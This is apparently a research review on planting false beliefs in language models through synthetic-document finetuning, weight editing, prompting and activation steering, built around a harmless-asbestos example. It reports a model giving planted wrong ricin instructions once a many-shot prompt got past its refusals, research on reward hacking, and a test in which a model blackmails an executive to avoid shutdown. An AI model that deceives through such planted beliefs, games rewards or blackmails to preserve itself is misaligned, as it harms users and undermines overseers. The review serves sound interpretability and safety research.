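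Results like these make it hard to measure with one number whether a model believes something. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates part of the study, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. For example, an asbestos edit that changed the model's renovation plans but not its considered judgment about asbestos would be useful to someone who wanted the plans changed, but only until a user asked the model to double-check.

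One result from the same study supports a deeper change. Wang, Griffin and colleagues taught Haiku wrong instructions for four dangerous tasks, including making ricin. The model still refused to help at first. When the researchers overcame its refusals with a prompt containing 400 sample exchanges, it almost always gave the wrong instructions. The implanted version had taken priority over the old one in a setting quite unlike a training document. But the researchers asked for the implanted content directly, so the result gives little evidence about whether the change reaches the consequences of that content.

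### How deep the beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues designed their tests of belief depth to look for consequences of the implanted belief. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared SDF with prompting and with mechanistic editing, which changes the weights directly. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit and made each clause of the universe context a separate one-sentence edit.

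They divided belief depth into generality, robustness and internal representation.

The researchers tested generality with three kinds of question, which the cake examples illustrate. The smart-oven code was a practical job. The kitchen safety question concerned a direct consequence of the claim without mentioning it. The bakery budget, the kind most remote from the claim, was a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation of a quantity nobody has looked up. To estimate the budget, a model has to consider how long an oven lasts, which depends on how hot it runs, which depends on the temperature at which cakes bake. Only the baking temperature is part of the implanted claim. A second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

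SDF and prompting both did well on all three kinds of question, except on the egregious claims. Some implanted beliefs affected answers on distant topics. For example, a model given the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest, and making many more edits per claim did not consistently help. This fits the evidence from ConceptEdit and RelEdit, and makes editing in the consequences one by one look even less promising.

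The scoring has a weakness. When the judge couldn't tell which version an answer fitted, the researchers dropped the question, so the score is:

belief rate = answers fitting the false claim / (answers fitting the false claim + answers fitting the true one)

The rate measures which version the model uses when one of them makes a visible difference, not how often the claim enters the model's reasoning. A model that usually answered vaguely and occasionally used the claim could therefore still score highly.

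The transcripts also leave some doubt about how much of this is reasoning. One claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a failing trading algorithm, the SDF model proposed adding "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring" and cited 2018 research by Dr. Elena Marconi. Both come directly from the universe context. The model did use the claim in a programming task, which is a very different kind of text from the training documents. But the task mentioned that traders cluster around certain percentage levels, so the model may have needed only to recognise the topic and recall what it had read. The oven estimate is better evidence of reasoning because it requires intermediate steps.

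**Robustness.** The researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while SDF models mostly kept defending it, and some tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the universe context. Sutradhar and Roger likewise found that facts taught through SDF resisted push-back better than facts supplied in a prompt, even for a model they had trained to believe its prompt.

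Slocum and colleagues tested whether an SDF model is only pretending to believe a false claim by comparing it with an ordinary model instructed to pretend that the claim was true. Both models gave the false answer to simple questions. When the researchers also asked the models to scrutinise their own reasoning, the ordinary model's score dropped, while the SDF model's score barely changed.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers tested six claims implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They extended its reasoning to as much as 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions, but it changed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one transcript, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still concluded that 450°F was right. Slocum and colleagues point out that the belief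 may be firm, or that current training may never have taught models to question their own beliefs. Developers could well start to train for that skill, and the experiment would then need repeating.

**Internal representation.** A truth probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal state h at the end of a statement and computes:

P(true) = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers fit w and b on 200 general-knowledge questions. On the implanted claims, the probe mostly rated the false version as true and the real version as false, after both prompting and SDF. Since prompted models abandon their claims so easily, passing this probe can't mean much by itself.

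They then built a harder test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 unedited facts. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. If a false fact escapes such a probe, no linear test of this kind can distinguish it from real knowledge. The probe caught most of the implanted false facts.

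The table gives the results for SDF by plausibility.

| Kind of claim | Example | Used in tasks and indirect reasoning | Survived the model's own critique | Escaped the harder probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | yes | yes | all |
| Event within the training data | A golfer turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | yes | yes | 3 of 5 |
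| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | yes | mostly | none |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | less reliably | mostly not | none |

The top row is weaker evidence than it looks. The real events in it were surprising, so even the unedited model often preferred the false version. A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to truth. Slocum and colleagues found that theirs partly detected how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents use words expressing surprise much more often than web text does.

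The researchers predicted how well SDF would work on each claim from the probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer over the true one. This measure of plausibility accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests. When the model was asked to rate how plausible each claim was, its ratings were much less predictive.

In the asbestos example, the claim that asbestos is harmless probably belongs in the bottom row, where SDF is least reliable, because the link between asbestos and cancer is about as well established as anything in a model's training data. SDF would be more likely to work for a narrower claim, such as that one treated form of the mineral releases no dangerous dust. More documents might still help with the broader claim, since they kept increasing belief in egregious claims after belief in the others had levelled off.

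Unlike the results on weight editing, these include some evidence about scale. Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment on models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that belief stayed steady or rose with size. In the GPT-4.1 series, the most capable models they tried, SDF worked best on the largest. However, they had tuned their method on Llama 3.3 70B, and some other model families scored about 20 per cent lower on the harder questions. Newer models are also much more capable than any they tested.

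### What the documents have to contain

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of training documents make a model believe the claim in them. They began with a deliberately poor set that was vague, inconsistent and full of placeholders, and had a language model improve one quality at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context strengthened belief a great deal, and so did making them state the claim more directly. Making them realistic helped much less, and it didn't matter whether the text quoted real institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with plain language weakened belief on some tests, but this rewrite also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

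The number of documents matters up to a point, with belief usually appearing between 2,000 and 10,000. For the more plausible claims, repeating a small set many times worked almost as well as using a large set once. Egregious claims needed more varied documents. With the amount of training held constant, cutting the set from 40,000 different documents to 2,000 lowered belief in the claim about code comments from 80 to 50 per cent on open-ended questions.

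The experiment most relevant to concepts varied the diversity of the documents while keeping their number at 40,000. The sets ranged from one made up entirely of paraphrases of the universe context to one generated from many different plans. The paraphrases did about as well as the diverse documents on direct questions but far worse on questions that tested consequences. This explains why Wang, Griffin and colleagues, who tested only direct questions about the claim, had earlier found paraphrases nearly as good as documents.

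The weight-editing studies found that after a one-sentence edit, a model could recite the new answer without its concept having changed. The same gap appears within SDF, and more diverse documents narrow it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the claim with the rest of its knowledge. But their universe contexts include some implications of the claim, and a model asked to write 40,000 documents about hot ovens will generate many more. Some of the documents may mention burns, fire codes or worn-out heating elements, so the trained model could instead be answering a question about kitchen safety from what those documents stated directly.

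*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gives a reason to take this view seriously. Across several datasets, models generalised better from information in the prompt than from finetuning on the same information. Finetuning did as well, and sometimes better, when the researchers first had a model draw inferences from the information in its prompt and then added those inferences to the training data. SDF works in a very similar way. One model writes documents with the universe context in its prompt, working out what follows from it, and another model is then trained on those documents. On this account, much of the propagation happens while the first model is writing.

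To tell whether training changed the concept or only taught the model a long list of answers, an experimenter would have to remove every document that mentions a chosen consequence, such as the wear on ovens, and test whether the trained model still infers it. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants the edit to work, but no set of documents covers every consequence of a concept, and memorised answers would not extend to the cases the documents miss.

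### Documents labelled as false

If a model accepted a claim by weighing the evidence for it, a warning that the evidence was fake should keep the model from accepting the claim. Slocum and colleagues tested this by putting a disclaimer at the top of every training document. In the mildest version, they wrote that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, they called it "a fake document from Makebelievistan". In the longest, they identified exactly which statements in the document were untrue.

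The disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims and had little or no effect on belief in the rest. The models understood the disclaimers. When asked directly whether such a document was trustworthy, they identified the disclaimer and classified the document as untrustworthy. Even without disclaimers, the original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs.

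The belief formed despite 40,000 warnings, which could mean that it is deeply embedded, but could equally mean that this kind of training is not very sensitive to context. The loss rewards the model for predicting the body of the document, which asserts the claim throughout. A warning at the top is only a few tokens out of 500. It can make the claim easier to predict in that document, but a change to the weights that makes the claim likely everywhere will also lower the loss, and may be easier to reach through training.

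Both can be true because they concern different stages. The tests of depth measure what a model does with a claim after training, while the disclaimers concern how the model learned it, a process that looks nothing like persuasion. This is a worry for anyone training models on ordinary text, because a large collection of plausible rumours might leave a model believing some of them even if each is labelled false.

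The context in which a model learns false facts can affect whether it believes them. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt gave the false facts, said that they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the system prompt, the belief disappeared. They suggest that the model learned the facts as part of a role it was playing, so its ordinary answers did not change. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document, instead of in a conversation, weakened the belief but did not prevent it.

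*To what extent is Qwen3 32B predicting its persona?* describes a related case, in which a model was trained on documents to the effect that "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". The model then acted as if X were true only when its system prompt called it Qwen3. The effect was smaller when the belief would harm the user. The documents covered both who held the belief and the fact that it was false, and the model learned a claim about a character instead of the world. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report something similar for behaviour. Documents that discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in the scoring of its tasks, without showing it doing so, could raise or lower how often a model exploited such flaws.

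These results suggest that a model doesn't learn a claim as fact when the training ties it to a speaker or a role, but tends to when the claim is only preceded by a warning. This could be a problem for someone trying to implant a concept. If most of the documents describing asbestos as harmless were statements by one manufacturer, the model might learn only that the manufacturer says so.

### Where the spread stopped

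*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* provides the most direct evidence against broad propagation. Besides the political conversations, it tested SDF with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of the model's answers to directly related questions, but not its answers to tangential questions or its behaviour on downstream tasks.

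This seems to contradict the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose models used implanted claims in code and in cost estimates. The difference in subject may be part of the explanation. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F needs no further opinion to change a smart oven's setting. But facts about factory farming change what a model recommends for dinner only if the model also gives animal suffering some weight in that decision. If its recommendations stay the same, that could mean that the model never learned the facts, or that it learned them and they didn't affect its choice. Slocum and colleagues list beliefs about values among the things they did not test.

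An asbestos edit would fall in between. Whether asbestos causes cancer is a question of fact, and models already advise people to avoid cancer, so changing what a model believes about that fact should change its advice. Whether to spend money on removing asbestos from a school also involves values, so the experiment on contested subjects may be a better guide to how the edit would affect the model's answer to that question.

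Training on a false fact can also shift beliefs that have nothing to do with it. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to measure how SDF changes the model's credence in related statements. For example, someone who learns that astronomers found a new planet in 2025 should think it more likely that publishers will update astronomy textbooks in 2026. The post compares a 3-billion-parameter model with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In the smaller model, related beliefs consistently moved in the expected direction, but control beliefs that should not have changed moved too. In Llama 3, the control beliefs mostly stayed the same, but the related beliefs did not always move much. What looks like propagation in a small model may therefore partly be the model becoming worse at telling true statements from false ones. Two models are too few to show how this changes with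 size, and a probe's reading can differ from the model's answer.

### Traces of the training

A further objection is that SDF doesn't so much change a concept as make the model preoccupied with it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides the strongest evidence. The method compares the internal states of a model before and after finetuning on text that has nothing to do with the training. For each of the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web documents, it takes the average difference at a middle layer:

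δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after finetuning − hⱼ before finetuning)

δ was easy to interpret. If finetuning had affected only the model's knowledge of cakes, δ should have carried little information, because hardly any of these documents mention cakes. But when the researchers translated δ into tokens for a model trained on the false baking facts, they got words such as "culinary". When they added a multiple of δ to the model's state and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced something resembling a scientific article on cake baking.

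They examined 33 finetuned models this way, 20 of them trained with SDF. An AI agent given these readings was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as an agent that could only question the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Removing the δ direction made the finetuned models worse at predicting their training documents and better at predicting unrelated text, as one would expect if the models had overfit.

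The preoccupation with the implanted subject also affects behaviour. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval in the United States. Without countermeasures, the model might bring up Relyvrio when someone asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. When the researchers told models that their recent training had included some false information and asked what it was, the models sometimes named the implanted subject. The models named it about as often when told that the information was true, so they were naming it because training had made it likely to come up, not because they had detected that it was false.

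This preoccupation could account for some of the apparent generality of SDF. A model that mentions oven temperatures at every opportunity will also mention them in an answer about bakery budgets, and a judge may mistake that for inference. If preoccupation were the whole explanation, reducing it should also reduce the belief.

Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made the models bring up the subject less often. The masked tag helped further, apparently because the model learns to mention the subject only when the tag is present. The models almost entirely lost the ability to name what they had been taught, but their belief in the implanted claims stayed about as strong. The main results on Fermi estimates and debates all come from models trained this way.

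Even these models mention the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model does, and they often bring it up when asked whether they hold any surprising beliefs, because so many of the training documents describe the claim as surprising. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that mixing in ordinary data removes most of the readable bias, but in some cases the model then learns the intended claim less well. Slocum and colleagues trained a small model on 8,000 synthetic documents diluted with extra web text, which reduced the traces and preserved the belief but required much more computation.

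## The view that reasoning at answer time carries the edit

SDF trains the model on documents that spell out many of an edit's consequences. On a third view, this is unnecessary because a model that can recall the edited fact can work out its consequences while answering. For example, a model that recalls the edited claim that asbestos is harmless, and already knows that respirators protect people from harmful dust, can conclude that asbestos is no reason to wear one.

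### Stating the fact in the prompt

Early evidence for this came from RippleEdits, a benchmark Cohen and colleagues published in 2023. It takes several thousand edits from the database Wikidata and tests each with about 19 to 27 questions on average, under six criteria. The table shows one question for each criterion, after an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

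| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
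| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | the same person as before |

The researchers compared three weight-editing methods (ROME, MEMIT and MEND) with a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. They scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model had known the original facts. The weight-editing methods averaged 38 to 66 per cent. The prompt beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

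So a model can combine a new fact with old ones when the new fact is in its prompt. But the result is weak evidence for reasoning in steps, because the models had at most 20 tokens per answer, which left little room to write out steps. The prompt also helped more on some tests than on others. With the fact in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 86 per cent on Compositionality I for popular subjects, 66 per cent on Compositionality II and 31 per cent on logical generalisation. In a sample of 100 logical questions, it declined to answer 49.

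After most failed edits, the model no longer gave the old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits and found the original answer in about a fifth of them. In 45 per cent the model declined to answer, and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant one. Only the first group fits the idea of surface compliance, in which the old knowledge persists beneath the edit. In the other cases the edit seems to have disturbed the old knowledge without replacing it with anything usable.

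Newer weight-editing methods have not solved this. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested five of them on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using RippleEdits (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, 2026). On average, the edited model gave the right new answer for 63 per cent of the facts that should have changed, but lost 65 per cent of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit was one of the better methods at changing the right facts (67 per cent), but it lost the most nearby facts (71 per cent). These losses are a problem for deduction because the nearby facts are often the premises the model would have to reason from. However, GPT-J is an old model with no training as a chatbot, so these results are weak evidence of what a modern model does with an edit when it can reason before answering.

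### Direct and compositional generalisation

Ye and colleagues argue that the usual tests hide what edited models can do. Suppose an edit makes o₁* the answer for subject s₁ and relation r₁, and the model already knows that relation r₂ leads from o₁* to o₂*. Researchers have mostly looked for what Ye and colleagues call direct generalisation, in which the edit by itself makes the combined question lead straight to the final answer:

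(s₁, r₁, r₂) → o₂*

A typical test gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", and checks how probable the right next words are. The model cannot name the father first.

The results have been poor because, they argue, one edited sentence leaves such questions open. An editor can add combined questions to the training data, which is roughly what SDF does, but that takes much more work than a single edit. Most researchers have instead tried to design the weight change to favour the right answers. Ye and colleagues show that this approach is fragile. MEMIT and most related methods search for the new internal vector in very large steps, a setting that later researchers copied from the original code, and the resulting vectors lie well outside the model's normal range. On Llama 3.1 8B, cutting the step size by a factor of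 50 reduced unwanted side effects more than did MEMIT-LTI, a refinement of MEMIT with three extra constraints designed for that purpose. Nobody had treated the step size as important because it doesn't affect how well the model learns the edited sentence.

The alternative is compositional generalisation. Here each relation is a function, and the edit changes one value of one function:

φ₁(s₁) = o₁*

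The model already has the function for the next step, φ₂(o₁*) = o₂*, and a general procedure C for taking a question q apart and calling the functions it needs. The answer is then:

f(s₁, r₁, r₂) = C(φ₁, φ₂; q)

If each function gives the right value and C still works, the model answers the combined question correctly even though that question never appeared in training. Developers develop C mainly by training models on conversations and rewarding them for solving problems, so Ye and colleagues expected it to work in a chat but not when the model completes a bare sentence.

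The test used EVOKE, a benchmark of false facts. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The question is what famous food people associate with the city he comes from, and the answer after the edit is cheesesteaks. The model received one edit at a time, then the question as an ordinary user message, with no instruction to reason. A second language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded each answer from 0 to 5 on the quality of its reasoning from the new fact. The table gives the average grades, rescaled to 100.

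| Model | Unedited | Finetuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 8 | 33 | 25 | 50 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 18 | 10 | 55 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 17 | 22 | 65 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 50 | 43 | 66 | 61 |

Of these old editing methods, only ROME left most of a concept's examples where they were, and it did fairly well in a chat. Most grades were extreme. For ROME on Qwen3.5, 57 per cent of answers got full marks and 24 per cent got zero, which suggests the model either used the new fact all the way through or didn't use it at all. Among its correct answers, 81 per cent went through the intermediate step, compared with 75 per cent before the edit. On a sample of 100 answers, human graders gave almost the same average grade as the language model grader.

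The low scores for finetuning also fit the theory, since recalling the edited fact doesn't help if the edit damages C. On Mistral, finetuning taught the model the edited fact perfectly but left it barely able to write, with a fluency score of 21 out of 100.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from reasoning, because Ye and colleagues did not ask the same questions with reasoning forbidden and grade the answers in the same way. Their sentence-completion figures are not a substitute, because they measure how often the model rates the edited object above the correct final answer. Ye and colleagues also report that stronger models did better, and the scores for MEMIT rise with model strength, from 47 to 61. But the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, still reached about 50 with ROME. If a model that weak can do half of the task, either the task needs very little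 reasoning or something else is helping.

Some of the successes are also less impressive on inspection. After an edit that set the official language of "English plural" to German, the model correctly placed the language in the West Germanic family, but the same answer would be correct for English. Another edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil. The model correctly named the places where Tamil is official, but it also made the play fit the edit by calling it a "Tamil epic poem".

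Writing out the steps may help because of how weight edits work. ROME and related methods tie an edit to the subject's name, so a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records may not trigger an edit to Prince. Once the model has written "the founder was Prince", the name passes through the edited layers like any other text and can trigger the edit. A model that began its answer about old lagging by noting that it often contains asbestos would similarly trigger an edit to the concept of asbestos, while one that went straight to a recommendation might not. None of these studies tested this mechanism directly.

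### Training a model to believe its prompt

Putting the fact in the prompt makes recall easy, though models tend to cite the prompt as their source. To train one that would treat the fact as its own knowledge, Sutradhar and Roger had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, from astronomy to video games, and took roughly 1,000 of them for their main model. For each fact F they generated close to 500 documents that assumed it was true, then trained Qwen3-8B to predict each document with its fact in a tag at the start:

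L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | F, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the SDF loss with F added to the model's input. Because F changes from one document to the next, learning to use whatever the tag contains reduces the loss more than memorising any one claim. The researchers mixed in some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary requests in which the tag was empty, missing or irrelevant.

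At test time they put an unfamiliar false fact in the tag. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its private reasoning. On simple questions, the model met this standard 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On facts from RippleEdits and from FEVER, a set of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia, the rate was lower, rising from about 16 per cent after 100 training facts to about 60 per cent after 4,000.

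Larger models, such as those companies now deploy, may be harder to train in this way. Qwen3.6-27B acted on the fact in about 90 per cent of answers, but in at most 20 per cent it did so without citing the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing its source. This raised the belief rate, to the level of SDF on some tests. But the training rewarded almost exactly what they were measuring, and they acknowledge that the model may only have learned not to mention the tag.

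Challenging the model's answer is a better test, since the reward did not cover it. A simulated user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted its answer. The original model still held to the false fact in 0.6 per cent of conversations, the trained model in 47 per cent, and the version with reinforcement learning in 55 per cent. SDF models held to it more often than either of the trained versions. They also did better on questions that assumed the true fact, where the model had to contradict the user to stay consistent with the false one.

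The researchers also examined the model's internal states with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a middle-layer state into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" just after the model read the tag. The count was 0.53 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones in the original model, and about 0.01 for both in the trained model. Training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to roughly 0.3, so the model may have become less inclined to mark anything as false, though the drop could also mean that it accepted the tagged facts. Before reinforcement learning, the count for a given fact did not predict whether that fact would survive a challenge.

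High belief rates don't guarantee good reasoning either. One tag gave 1992 as the year the Hubble telescope launched (the real year was 1990), and the model was asked how many shuttle missions flew between the 1986 *Challenger* disaster and that launch. It answered that none did. But shuttles had been flying again since 1988, and a later Hubble launch would only add missions. The judge still counted this as belief because the answer used the date in the tag.

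### Reasoning that rejects the edit

A model that writes out its steps can also abandon the edited fact partway through. In one of the zero-scoring answers that Ye and colleagues print, an edited Qwen3.5 stated the new fact as its first step, then retracted it and finished with the original fact.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, studied this in models that read images as well as text. (Their first author, Han Huang, is not the Huang of the GPT-J experiments.) Their edits give the subject of a photograph a false identity. For example, one edit identifies the institution in a photograph of the Central Library of UNAM, the national university in Mexico City, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The researchers separated conflict cases like this one, in which the image contradicts the edit, from normal cases. An image counted as contradicting the edit if it contained text naming the real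 subject or showed a different category of thing, such as a cartoon when the edit named a living person.

The researchers stated the edited fact in the prompt and asked the model about a different photograph of the same subject. An answer counted as a success only if it matched the edit and the model had based it on the edited fact. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Model | Normal cases | Conflict cases |
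|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.7 | 6.1 |
| Vision-R1 | 57.2 | 10.8 |

Vision-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the edited fact contradicted a picture, the model tended to describe the picture, note the contradiction, and then answer based on the picture. The standard test did not detect this because the model never reasons during it. The test feeds the model the desired answer one word at a time and checks whether each word was the most likely next one. Scores on it were close to 100 per cent.

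Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to models' ability to reason against an edit. But Qwen2.5-VL did worst in their table, even though it does not write out its reasoning by default. LLaVA-1.5 is also the oldest and weakest of the three models, so better models may rely more on what they detect in the image, whether or not they write out their reasoning.

The models did even worse on two-step questions, which required them to identify the thing in the photograph and then answer something about it. With the edited fact in the prompt, they used the edited identity as the intermediate step in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, even when the image did not contradict it. They almost always relied on the image instead. LLaVA-1.5 could almost always give the edited identity when asked for it, but did not use it in the next step. This is direct evidence against the claim that recalling an edit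 is enough for a model to reason with it. The difference from the results of Ye and colleagues is probably due to the image, which gives the model another way to complete the first step. Their text-only questions had no such alternative.

CRANE, Huang and colleagues' proposed remedy, is a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained to put the edited fact first. They finetuned it on 6,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that acknowledges the image, changes direction with a word such as "however", and commits to the edit. The success rate in conflict cases rose to 96.9 per cent. On two-step questions in conflict cases, the model used the edited identity 96.9 per cent of the time, but its final answer was right in only 40.8 per cent. Some of those errors may have occurred because the model lacked the second fact, but even when it recalled the edit and reasoned from it,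 it usually missed the consequence. The training also instilled something closer to a habit of using the edited fact than a belief in it, since that fact still influenced the reasoning or the answer about a third of the time when the photograph had nothing to do with the edit.

Other information could contradict an edit about asbestos. A user might paste in a site survey that lists the hazards, or the model might recall, halfway through its reasoning, that asbestos causes mesothelioma. Editing a single sentence leaves that knowledge in place. The reasoning model that Slocum and colleagues trained with SDF seldom changed its position partway through, perhaps because the thousands of training documents had altered much of the surrounding evidence along with the claim.

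### A consequence nobody asks about

In nearly all of these tests, the question contains a cue to the edit. Ye and colleagues name the subject and both relations, and CRANE shows a photograph. The formula for compositional generalisation assumes such a cue, because the procedure C uses the question to choose which functions to call.

Suppose instead that a potter asks the edited model for a cheap way to insulate a kiln. Asbestos is cheap and withstands great heat, and the main reason not to use it is that it causes cancer. If the model's concept of asbestos had changed, the model should suggest it, perhaps with a note about the law. But the question doesn't mention asbestos, and modern advice on kilns leaves it out, so a model that had only stored the new sentence would probably recommend firebrick and ceramic fibre. If the potter then asked about asbestos, the same model could retrieve the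 edit, reason correctly from it and answer that asbestos would work just as well.

The chance that a model acts on an edit is therefore a product of several chances, each depending on the ones before:

P(acts on edit) = P(subject comes up) × P(edit recalled) × P(edit kept) × P(deduction correct)

The first term is one when the question names the subject. For the potter's question it may be close to zero, and skill at deduction doesn't raise it. A model that reasons at length might list heat-resistant materials until it reaches asbestos, so the term can grow with the amount of reasoning. None of these studies measured it.

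Keeping the fact in the prompt means the model reads about asbestos before every answer, but it doesn't settle when the model should use the fact. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately trained their model to leave a fact out when it was unrelated to the question, so a person or a system has to judge what is related. Systems such as CRANE, which store many edits and retrieve the relevant ones, have the same problem. They look for edits that resemble the question, so they can miss an edit about a harmless fibre when the question is about kilns.

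Sutradhar and Roger's practical tasks come closest to testing this view. In one, the tag described New York City as the capital of Canada, located in the Himalayas, and the user asked for an itinerary for a visit to Canada's capital. The user also asked the model to keep climate, terrain and altitude in mind, which supplied most of what the model would otherwise have had to think of itself. Even with such hints, the trained models cited the prompt much more often on these tasks than on direct questions about causes or quantities.

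Sutradhar and Roger also tried a scenario in which nobody asks about the fact. The model works as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and finds evidence of his affair in the inbox. They added the fact that the mailbox was a real corporate account, to see whether believing this would change the model's behavior. The 27-billion-parameter model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with the fact in the tag and 13 of 120 without it, which is no clear difference. This is weak evidence either way, because the model wrote that it might be in a test in only 5 of 120 runs to begin with, so there was almost no suspicion for the fact to reduce.

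SDF tends to make a model bring up the implanted subject. This is a nuisance in most conversations, but it helps here because it raises the chance that the model will bring up the edit without being prompted, which recall and deduction leave low. Slocum and colleagues asked kitchen-safety questions that didn't mention the baking temperature, and their results are some evidence that SDF can affect answers without a direct cue. However, a question about ovens is a stronger hint than one about kilns would be.

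Recall plus deduction therefore amounts to a changed concept for questions that name the thing, but not for decisions where the model has to think of it without being reminded. An edited model that overlooks asbestos today will be just as likely to overlook it tomorrow, because its weights stay the same between conversations. A person who learned yesterday that asbestos was harmless might also forget to suggest it to the potter, and nobody would say that this person had only memorised a sentence. But the person may remember the next time, and the new belief gradually becomes part of how they think about insulation.

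## The view that the internal representation is the thing to change

The fourth view is that an editor should change the model's internal state directly, because weights and prompts affect the answer only through that state. If the state for "asbestos" represented a harmless fibre, the later layers would compute the answer as if asbestos were harmless.

### Adding, removing and replacing a vector

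The simplest activation intervention adds a vector to the state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's state for one token at one layer, and v is a vector of the same length that represents a concept. α sets the strength of the edit, and h′ is the state the next layer receives. Researchers can make this edit for one token or all of them, and at one layer or several. They call this activation steering, and have used it to control behaviors such as whether a model refuses a request.

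The hard part is finding v. The usual method, which *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) summarises, is to run the model on contrasting texts and subtract one average state from the other:

v = average of h over texts with the concept − average of h over texts without it

To remove a concept, an editor can make α negative, or subtract exactly the part of h that lies along v:

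h′ = h − v(h·v)/(v·v)

To replace one concept with another, the editor measures how much of each the state contains and exchanges the two amounts. If the state contains a lot of "spider" and very little "ant", it will contain a lot of "ant" and very little "spider" after the exchange, and the rest of the state will be unchanged.

The truth probes of Slocum and colleagues detect information in a model's state, but they cannot show that the model uses it. Interventions can show this, because if changing the information changes the answer, the model was using it.

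### An olive made of metal

Hernandez and colleagues carried out an early direct test of whether changing one feature of a concept changes others. They used REMEDI, which computes the added vector from a phrase, to edit the representation of an olive in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The phrase described the olive as made of metal. Metal things tend to be shiny and inedible, so if the edit had changed the concept, the model should also have become more likely to describe an olive as shiny.

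To find out which features go together, they used the McRae norms, a psychological dataset of 541 everyday concepts and 2,526 features. For each concept, it records how many of thirty people named each feature. From these figures, Hernandez and colleagues estimated how likely a thing with feature f₁ is to have feature f₂ as well:

p(f₂ | f₁) = (1/N) Σ p(f₂ | c)·p(f₁ | c)

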